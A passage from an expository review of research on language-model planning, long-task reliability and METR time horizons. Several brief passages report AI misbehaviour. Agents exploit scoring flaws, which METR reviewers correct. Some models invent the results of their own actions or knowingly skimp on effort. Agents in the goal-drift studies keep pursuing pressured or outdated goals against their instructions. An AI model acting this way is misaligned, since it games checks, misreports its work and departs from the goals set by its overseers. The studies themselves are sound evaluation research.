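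Each model received the PDDL files, two solved problems from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, so it couldn't run a search program. VAL checked the result. The classical planners had 30 minutes for each task. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
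| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

These figures are from the May 2026 version. The first version, which appeared in November 2025 as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, had weaker results. The best model then, GPT-5, only tied with LAMA at 204 tasks. With random names, GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks, while LAMA still solved all 204. In the later version, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks after the renaming and finished three behind the best planner.

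The totals combine very different results across domains. GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner tasks and 38 in Childsnack, while LAMA solved 15 and 18. In the other six domains combined, LAMA solved 171 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122. The models lag most clearly in Rovers, where GPT-5 solved 14 tasks and LAMA solved 34, and in Miconic, where GPT-5 solved 35 and LAMA solved every task. A different choice of domains could therefore have produced a different winner.

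Planners can lose to models in Spanner, a domain where an agent walks down a one-way path to a gate, collecting spanners to tighten the nuts there. Each spanner works only once. Under a heuristic in which nothing ever becomes false, a used spanner remains usable, so having one spanner scores as well as having ten. A model can read the rules and pick up every spanner on the way. This may explain much of the models' lead, and if so, the lead reflects a weakness of one heuristic more than any great skill at searching.

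Random names do not always hurt performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 28 Blocksworld tasks with random names and 21 with ordinary ones, although across all domains it wrote much longer reasoning when the names carried no meaning. DeepSeek R1, by contrast, fell from 19 Blocksworld tasks to 3 with random names.

The models succeed, but they use far more computing resources than LAMA. LAMA ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, whereas DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. GPT-5's runs for the first version cost about $100, or less than 30 cents a task. That is cheaper than o1-preview was on tiny problems, but running LAMA costs almost nothing.

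### Valid plans and good plans

Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, however wasteful. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan. They used Blocksworld problems in which a few target blocks lie buried in separate towers and the goal is to build one new tower from them. The length of the shortest plan then follows from a formula. With *k* target blocks, it is

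2 × (the total number of blocks lying on top of targets) + 2(*k* − 1).

Moving each covering block to the table takes two actions, as does putting each target except the bottom one in place.

These problems resemble Bachmann and Nagarajan's example of roads out of Paris. Each tower is like a road leading away from the table, and the PDDL file lists its blocks in scrambled order. To dig in the right tower, a model has to trace a chain of facts before it writes the first action. Gemini did this for problems with more than 100 target blocks, at sizes where LAMA failed or gave wasteful plans. It also found optimal plans when the researchers restated the problem as an abstract graph with no mention of blocks, though it began to fail at smaller sizes. Its written reasoning showed signs of simulating the moves one by one. Writing before answering thus gives a model room to trace the chain, which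 it lacks if it has to start with the first action.

The comparison overstates Gemini's ability, however, because the planners had only 60 seconds per problem. Digging out each block in turn is also always the best approach here, so the model didn't need to search once it had found this approach. When the researchers put two target blocks in each tower, so that the order of digging mattered, Gemini still solved about 58% of problems but found the shortest plan for only 10%. Even on the simpler version, it found the shortest plan for 21%, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of "near-perfect precision".

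### The parts of planning that models find hard

A total score doesn't show which step of planning went wrong, so *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests models on eight kinds of question that a classical planner has to answer as it works. It contains 1,040 questions from 13 domains. In the three-block problem, for example, a model might have to list every action possible at the start, name a landmark, or name an action that can never become possible, such as stacking A on itself.

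The tests covered 15 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3 and R1, o1-preview, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS models, which were the newest. The best model overall, o1-preview, scored 89% on predicting what an action changes and 80% on choosing a next action that brings the goal closer. It scored only 44% on listing all the possible actions and 12% on naming an action that can never become possible.

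These scores probably understate what reasoning models can do. Kokel and colleagues cut off every answer at 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for GPT OSS, and reasoning models often write far more than that before they answer. The cutoff would help explain why R1 did worse on six of the eight tasks than V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model. Corrêa and colleagues imposed no limit of their own.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the same questions to newer open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters. They then borrowed a method from educational testing, which infers a student's abilities from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The pattern fitted two abilities better than one. In their model, the probability of a correct answer is

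σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are how much the question demands of each, and σ turns any number into a probability. Because the two factors multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

One ability, called operational reasoning, is working out what is possible now and what an action will change. It improved with model size and with written reasoning. The other, called structural enumeration, is working out what could ever happen from the current state and what has to happen on every route to the goal, and it hardly improved.

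An intervention supports this reading. Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9% on questions about facts that can never come true, and 70.0% when the researchers gave it a verified list of everything reachable. Its score fell to 35.4% when it had to write a program to produce the list, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. The verified list barely helped on questions about actions that can never become possible, raising the score from 6.9% to 10.0%, so enumerating what is reachable can't be the whole difficulty.

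These results are compatible with Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. To find a plan, a system needs only one route to the goal, but to show that something can never happen, it has to rule out every route. The same difference may explain why o1-preview solved nearly all the solvable problems but also wrote plans for impossible ones. Huang and colleagues didn't test systems such as GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, so it is unknown whether the strongest models still have this weakness.

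### Letting a planner do the search

Classical planners are fast and reliable, but they need a formal description of the problem, which hardly anyone outside the field can write. Language models can read a request in plain English. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) proposed that models could offer plausible suggestions in many more domains than planners cover. Several kinds of hybrid system have since combined the two.

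In Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan, a validator checks it, and the model tries again until a plan passes. By 2024, this method had solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems using models that did poorly on their own. Any plan that passes is valid, but the model may never produce one.

Other hybrids have the model write the PDDL and leave the search to a planner. Translating only the goal is now fairly easy. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) evaluated six models on informally worded goals from video game testers, and each translated more than 92% of them correctly.

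Writing the whole domain is harder, because the model has to supply rules that the description leaves out. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes the PDDL files, checks them for errors with VAL, and runs Fast Downward to look for a plan. Another call to the model then compares the plan with the original English and reports anything physically impossible, and the agent revises the files. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 95 of 106 problems this way and 79 when it wrote plans directly. Earlier hybrids with the same model solved at most 48, so adding a planner can easily make results worse.

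The check against the English description mattered most. In one domain, where a robot arm sorts coloured rings on pegs, models often left out the rule that a ring underneath another can't move. The planner's solution was then correct for the problem as written, but not for the intended one. Without the check, the agent's success in this domain fell from 93% to 40%. The full system also took in about 70 times as much text as input as the model did when planning directly. Weaker models mostly failed to write valid PDDL.

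A model can also write planning code instead of describing the problem for a planner. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had models write the heuristic in Python for an ordinary search program. In *GenePlan* (2026), models wrote and repeatedly improved a program that solves any task in a given domain. These programs averaged 0.91 on a scale where 1 means matching the best known plan on every task. Fast Downward, given 30 minutes per task, scored 0.93. The models, from the GPT-4o generation, struggled to write working programs when the researchers removed the meaningful names from the PDDL.

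### How much of the retrieval argument survives

The claim that language models cannot plan by themselves is no longer tenable for formal planning problems. Models that could only retrieve plans should fail when the familiar names are removed from a problem. Nearly every model before o1 did, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 of 245 tasks. The tasks were new, and models in the same tests wrote valid plans hundreds of steps long, in which one wrong action would have made the whole plan invalid. Piecing together remembered solutions can't plausibly produce such plans.

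Names still matter to many models. GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer problems without meaningful names. In an experiment by Debnath and colleagues, renaming only the predicates (the words for facts, such as "clear") reduced the share of a model's Blocksworld plans that were valid from 67.5% to 40.0%. This weakness is real but much smaller than the argument implies.

A narrower version of the argument, that the model recalls a general method, is harder to dismiss. Replacing a domain's words with random strings leaves its structure intact, and Corrêa and colleagues report that the model recognised disguised domains. A model that recognises Blocksworld can recall that putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up always works. It has then retrieved the idea behind the plan, though it still has to apply the method to hundreds of blocks without a mistake, the kind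 of endurance that tests such as SokoBench and the Tower of Hanoi examine. Bohnet and colleagues' results fit this account, since Gemini's plans became wasteful when digging out one block after another stopped being the best approach.

Testing whether a model can find a method for itself requires a domain with new rules. Laule and colleagues invented the rings-and-pegs domain for their study, and DeepSeek v4 Flash, planning directly, solved 29 of the 30 problems. The model had certainly not memorised those plans, but stacked rings behave a lot like stacked blocks, and the names were meaningful. A domain with unfamiliar rules and random names would be a harder test, especially if some of its problems had no solution.

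## Keeping to a plan and a goal over many steps

A model that knows a correct plan can still fail to carry it out. LeCun's argument about compounding errors is mostly about failures of this kind. On his assumptions, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *n* steps with probability

*p*ⁿ.

Setting this equal to one half and solving for *n* gives the number of steps that the model can complete half the time:

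*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | about 69 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | about 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | about 6,930 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same assumptions as LeCun but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times longer. Tests made up of short questions can therefore suggest that progress has stalled when models are getting much better at long tasks.

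The arithmetic is undisputed, but how well it describes a model's performance depends on whether the success rate stays the same throughout a task, whether mistakes are independent, and whether the model can recover from one.

### Following a supplied plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "chair" is 12 and "bread" is −30, the total after both words is −18.

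The researchers first tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about a 50% chance of reaching turn 69 without a mistake.

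Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. This could have been because the context was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. They scored only the latest addition, so an earlier wrong total did not itself count against the model. When the record contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect at turn 100. Models did worse as the researchers inserted more wrong totals, and larger models were no less affected.

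Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before. The most likely continuation of a list of incorrect sums is another incorrect sum. Self-conditioning means that mistakes are not independent, and that long tasks are even harder than LeCun's formula implies.

The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have shifted them from producing likely continuations toward producing correct results. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help because the model then works through each new turn afresh. Telling models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, because the checking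 used up the context window and introduced new mistakes.

In another version of the task, the model received all the words at once, and the researchers looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out their reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 handled no more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, it made about one in every 10,000 steps. A model that went wrong on 1% of its tokens and never recovered could not have added up a list that long so reliably.

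Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and an ordinary program does it perfectly. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed runs from three tests of agents on more realistic tasks. They judged that something like self-conditioning contributed to about 20% of the failures on GAIA, which asks research questions, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text. These estimates are rough because it is often debatable which step in a run was the mistake.

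### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment on carrying out many steps. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that included the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver must move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one peg to another using a third. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

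Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini solved the small puzzles, began to fail at seven or eight disks, and almost never solved puzzles slightly larger than that. As the puzzles approached this size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as evidence that the models have trouble following logical steps. The result also suggests that finding a plan was not the main obstacle, because the models failed at about the same size even when they were given the method.

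Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that Apple's test counted limits on output length as failures of reasoning. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution to a puzzle with about 12 disks, and Apple had tested larger puzzles. Some models stopped early and explained that the full list of moves would be too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and other models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. He also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

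In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger river crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They defended their main result by looking at where the first wrong move occurred. With eight disks, that was about move 40 of 255. A solution that only ran out of room would have been correct until it stopped. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limits and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have. That could explain an unfinished list of moves but not an illegal move near the beginning. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with a 30,000-token budget that no answer exhausted, and concluded that token limits were not the main problem. So output limits explain the failures on the largest puzzles but not those at eight or nine disks.

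The failures don't fit LeCun's formula very well either. If every move had the same chance of error, the first mistake should come at about the same point regardless of the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made a mistake before move 50 with twelve.

### A million steps, one at a time

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for every move. The model receives the solution method, the current position and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. It never receives a long record of earlier answers, so such a record can't cause errors.

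The software also asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of any other. Suppose that the model is right with probability *p*, which must be more than one half, and that all its wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. The chance of completing *s* steps is then

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

When *k* is 1, this is *p*ˢ, as in LeCun's formula. With *p* at 0.999, the chance of completing the million moves is practically zero when *k* is 1 and 99.9% when *k* is 3. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need few extra votes.

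Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and required a lead of three votes to accept an answer. The software threw away badly formatted answers and any longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were wrong far more often. The system completed the puzzle without error.

This result refutes the idea that compounding errors prevent systems built on language models from completing long tasks. But it relies on mistakes being independent, because voting cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Independence was a reasonable assumption for the Tower of Hanoi, where the moves are about equally easy. In a trial on 10,000 sampled moves, two runs of the model never got the same move wrong.

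In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where the assumption fails. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of *n* pieces start at opposite ends of a row and must swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers again supplied the method. With 12 or more pieces on each side, OpenAI's o4-mini chose the right move in nearly every position, but in a few hard positions it was wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with 15 pieces. In those positions a vote tends to confirm the wrong move, and later calls can't detect the error because each call is given only the current position.

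Their remedy was to have the model look a little further ahead when the votes on a move disagree. The model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it, and the software counts the votes for the move as it appears in these sequences. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction soon afterwards, which the model can detect and correct. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 pieces a side (195 moves), whereas voting on isolated moves stopped working beyond 11 pieces a side. Self-conditioning even helped here, because GPT-5.2 usually got the rest of a sequence right once it had the first move right.

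The hard positions mostly differed between models, so a vote among several models might avoid many of these failures. A harder problem for practical use is that someone must first divide the task into small steps, and a request to "improve our delivery service" doesn't come with a list of legal moves as a puzzle does.

### Twenty-five moves down a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide. The player starts at one end, the goal is at the other, and one box stands between them, so the player only has to keep moving in the same direction. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, and each appeared in four orientations. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT OSS 120B had to write out all the moves in one answer, and one move too many or too few counted as failure.

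Accuracy dropped steadily once the solution exceeded about 25 moves, and the models almost always failed on the longest corridors. An early version of the paper described this as "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". The published abstract instead attributes the drop to accumulated errors that the model cannot undo when it writes its answer in a single pass.

Monti and colleagues' more specific explanation is that the models miscount. To write the right number of moves, a model has to count a long row of identical symbols on the map. A small chance of losing count at each square compounds as LeCun described. In long corridors, the models also often repeated the same move or line of reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

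The rest of the evidence supports this explanation. When the researchers let GPT-5-mini write the problem in PDDL and hand it to a classical planner, it did only slightly better. The planner worked correctly, but the model often described a corridor of the wrong length. It also had more trouble with vertical corridors than horizontal ones, although the plan is equally simple in both. GPT-5, the larger model in the same family, wrote its far longer valid plan for the lift problem from a PDDL file that names every passenger and floor. The 25-move limit therefore reflects how reliably these models read and count a particular kind of map, and is weak evidence of how far ahead they can plan.

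### Repairing mistakes

LeCun's formula also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovers on two sets of tasks that require a series of tool calls. A stronger model marked the errors. At least one error occurred in 79% of the runs on one set and 96% on the other. Qwen3-8B later repaired about 19% of its wrong steps, and in 14% of the runs with errors it repaired all of them. For a model of this size, LeCun's assumption is therefore false but close to accurate.

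Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but they may not be better at correcting them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models that had to correct their own answers without outside help. GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model was right 94% of the time and corrected only 16.7%. A strong model's few errors are probably on the hardest questions, where a second attempt is also likely to fail.

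The survey adds that such unaided correction is unreliable and can make answers worse. But agents often have outside help, such as an error message from a crashed program or a failed test that points to the fault. In SokoBench, a miscounted corridor gives no such signal until the player fails to reach the goal, and the models never got to try their moves. How quickly errors compound therefore depends on both the model and how soon the task exposes them.

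### Full use of one's abilities

An agent can also fail at a long task without making any outright mistake, because its goal-directedness is low. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, devised a way to measure this. Their score compares what a model achieved with what random choices would have achieved and with the best result that its own abilities allow:

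goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give a tower of 15 centimetres, and the model can measure well enough to reach 18. If it builds a tower of 17 centimetres, its score is two thirds.

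Finding out what a model could have achieved is difficult, so the researchers gave each model the parts of the task separately. In one part, the model only had to estimate a block's height from noisy measurements, with no limit on how many it took. The researchers recorded the errors and simulated thousands of towers from them to see how well a model with that measuring skill should do.

Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was one part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but most models scored clearly below 1 on at least some tasks, even with five or fewer blocks. Context length did not explain the shortfall. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved but still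 fell short of what it could have built.

The models ranked in a similar order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly general trait. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the results of their own actions. Developers also train models to be brief, so a model that stops measuring may be following a different goal from the one in the prompt. A low score could also mean that the model lacked a method for combining the parts, although the researchers found that the models nearly always had the right approach.

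*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also raises the concern that inability can be mistaken for lack of effort. In its tests, an agent performed well when the researchers changed a task without making it harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. It did worse on harder tasks and when its surroundings contained something irrelevant that looked like a goal.

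### Drifting away from a goal

Over a long run, an agent may also start to pursue a different goal from the one it received. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested this over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. Every agent tended to drift more when the task required it to adapt over a long period and when it faced pressure to do something else. The researchers found evidence that as the context fills up, agents increasingly copy patterns from the earlier text, much as the models in the adding task copied their own mistakes.

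*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. An agent manages a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, but news items and messages from stakeholders push it to favour companies with low emissions. When the agent has invested all its money, the drift score is the share it put into the wrong companies. GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the other newer models stayed at or near zero.

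The researchers then let the newer models take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps. The instructions were still to maximise profit, but Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally continued the drift. Reasoning models resisted better, though only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal.

In a longer test, the agent had to reduce emissions first and return to maximising profit once it passed a threshold. GPT-4o-mini again ran the first part, which lasted 42 steps, before other models took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten steps of the handover. Most of the others recognised the right goal and put new money into profitable companies, but failed to sell the shares they already held. This looks more like the half-hearted effort that Everitt and colleagues measured than like forgetting the goal. Unclear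 instructions may explain part of it, since GPT-5-mini did much better when the prompt stated that the whole budget, including existing shares, was available.

An agent can also keep pursuing a goal after its instructions change. When the researchers replaced the instructions after 15 steps with the opposite goal, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently continued as before. With reasoning, Claude usually switched to the new goal. Whether an agent abandons a current goal or keeps an old one, it gives more weight to the record of its actions than to its instructions.

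These results come from ten runs per setting in one simulated market and varied a lot between runs. Taking over another agent's record had different effects in a second simulation, which involved ranking patients in an emergency department. The newest model tested, GPT-5.1, dates from 2025, so later models may be more resistant.

### Fresh contexts and written notes

If a long record causes a model to make mistakes, one remedy is to shorten it. Sinha and colleagues had the software keep only the most recent turns of the adding task. The fewer turns it kept, the longer Gemma 3 12B continued without mistakes. This works because the model needs only the latest total. It would work less well for an agent that handles customer complaints, which needs to keep track of the refunds it has promised.

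Many scaffolds give an agent a memory file for notes on its goal, progress and remaining tasks. When the context window fills up, the scaffold starts a new one that contains the notes but not the full record of earlier steps. Old mistakes and distractions disappear, but so does anything the agent failed to write down. If the notes contain an error, the agent may have no way to find out.

Under favourable conditions, a model can keep an exact record for a long time. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model carry out MD5, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file, through 196 tool calls, each dependent on the one before. A single wrong digit would normally spoil the fingerprint, and the paper presents its result as evidence against the pessimism that LeCun's formula encourages. Written records are still vulnerable to extra text in the context. In *Context Injection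 and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models wrote down a counter and read it back at every step. Inserting blocks of extra text harmed the counter far more than it harmed the work on each individual step.

Pushkin and Abbé compared two ways of restarting a model partway through a puzzle. The model either made as many moves as it chose before a new call took over from the current position, or made each move in a separate call. Separate calls generally worked better, so limiting the length of the context was not enough by itself. GPT-5.2 was an exception on the larger puzzles, because when it could make several moves in one call, it sometimes started from an easy position and then got through a hard one that it would have failed if given that position alone.

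Giving an agent a new context doesn't undo what it has already done. If it deleted the wrong file, the file is still missing. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves the agent's context and working environment together at regular checkpoints. After a mistake, the agent can return both to an earlier state and try again with information from the failed attempt. On a set of long engineering assignments, this achieved a higher success rate than the comparison methods. It requires an environment that software can restore, such as a folder of code, so it couldn't undo sending the wrong invoice to a customer.

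## How long a task AI agents can finish

A puzzle's length can be measured in steps, but hardly any paid work divides neatly into them. METR's time horizon instead measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. Forecasters rely heavily on this figure to predict when AI will take over large projects, though critics think it describes little beyond tidy test problems.

### From a stopwatch to a curve

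METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4.

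Next, an agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the job, and correct those scores. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It uses the logarithm of human time, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The curve can be written as

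P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose that an agent makes 60 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths, with these invented results:

| Human time | Successes out of 60 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 57 | 95% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 47 | 78% | 80% |
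| 2 hours | 31 | 52% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 11 | 18% | 20% |
| 32 hours | 4 | 7% | 6% |

The best fit is *h* = 2 hours and *k* = 1, which gives this agent a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be about 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

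The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only half an hour for a two-hour task. A developer also can't lengthen the horizon by combining small jobs. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

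A 50% success rate also averages over tasks with very different success rates. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came from random slips that built up over time, as in LeCun's formula, it should have succeeded about half the time on nearly every task. Many failures seem instead to come from something in the particular task that the agent can't do, much as o4-mini kept making mistakes in the same few checkers positions.

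### From four minutes to two working days

The table gives some of the 50% horizons from METR's second set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
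| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. Recent growth has been faster. METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

These rates depend on which tasks are in the set. When METR enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%, although the models hadn't changed. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. Both sets show exponential growth, so the choice of tasks affects the speed of growth much more than its overall shape.

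By spring 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. The newsletter Faster, Please! reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that the model had completed some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours, or two working days. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When an agent passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops.

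METR's next major update came on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research, which they also describe in the title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

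### How long the tasks take people

The accuracy of a time horizon depends on the human completion times used to calculate it, and for long tasks most of these times are estimates. Time Horizon 1.1 contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them, partly because timing people is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human timings for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

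The effect of errors in the human time estimates depends on which tasks they affect. If all the estimates were twice the true time, every model's horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the estimates for the longest tasks were twice the true time, GPT-4's horizon would stay at a few minutes, while the newest models' horizons would fall by up to half. That would remove up to one doubling, or about four months of progress at the rate since 2023. An error of that size would be serious in a forecast for next year, but small compared with the rise from 3.5 minutes to several hours.

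METR may also underestimate how long hard tasks take, because it averages only the successful attempts. If someone gives up after ten hours, METR leaves out that time.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR's human sample is very small and drawn from its own researchers' peers. METR's description partly supports this, since most of the people it timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR itself points out another distortion, which is that the people it hires have never seen the project before and so take longer than someone who works on it everyday. It therefore recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new employee or a freelancer, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

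### What the tasks leave out

Witkin's larger complaint is that the tasks are contrived, and he cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments. No task involves cooperating or competing with another agent, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have penalties for mistakes. A haulage firm with a rival, a limited number of trucks and customers who remember a late delivery would face all these difficulties at once.

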